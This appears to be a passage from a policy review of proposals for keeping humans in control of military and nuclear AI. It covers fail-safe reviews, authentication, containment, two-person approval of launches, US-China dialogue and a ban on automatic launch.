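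Kimball accepts that the necessary talks may appear unlikely, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal can start without them. Each country would carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks that its nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The new reviews would look for AI throughout these systems, including in intelligence analysis and targeting, not just in launch authority. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an Arms Control Association brief, had similarly warned that existing initiatives neglected the dangers of decision software and autonomous weapons.

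The reviews are hard to staff because people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear specialists do not understand advanced AI. The reviews also do little to reassure rivals if the results stay secret. Governments could at least tell each other that they had completed a review and what questions it covered. This would fit the approach to disclosure described above, since it shows effort to prevent accidents without making any threat more believable.

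*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) is a proposal from the research organisation Forethought that covers conventional as well as nuclear forces. Torges worries that replacing soldiers with obedient machines would let a hacker who compromised one computer, or one person planning a coup, take control of a large share of a military. He borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. Authentication ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one part of the network can reach. Checks on orders could require a second person to agree, or allow subordinates to refuse unlawful orders.

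Commanders have good reason to accept the first two, which protect their control. Torges expects more resistance to the third, which limits the commander. The third would also affect threats. Suppose two people must agree to a launch, and each would independently approve 10% of false launches and 90% of genuine responses. Together they would approve only 1% of false launches, but also only 81% of genuine responses. That is a small loss for most deterrent threats, though a leader who wanted to appear irrevocably committed might reject the rule. If both people relied on the same software, they would make the same mistakes more often and the safeguard would be weaker.

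China's views will matter for any of these rules that apply to both countries. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, also from September 2026, an American and a Chinese author consider steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI. A joint text like this can expose differences in what the two sides mean before officials negotiate, although its authors cannot commit either government.

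A common objection to any agreement is that AI changes too fast. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) responds that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so the relevant period is years rather than months. It adds that AI's commercial origins help, because some testing standards are already public and an agreement could refer to them. The objection is even weaker against a ban on automatic launch, because automatic launch does not depend on advanced AI. Such a ban would need to define the decision that a person must make, whatever software came before it.
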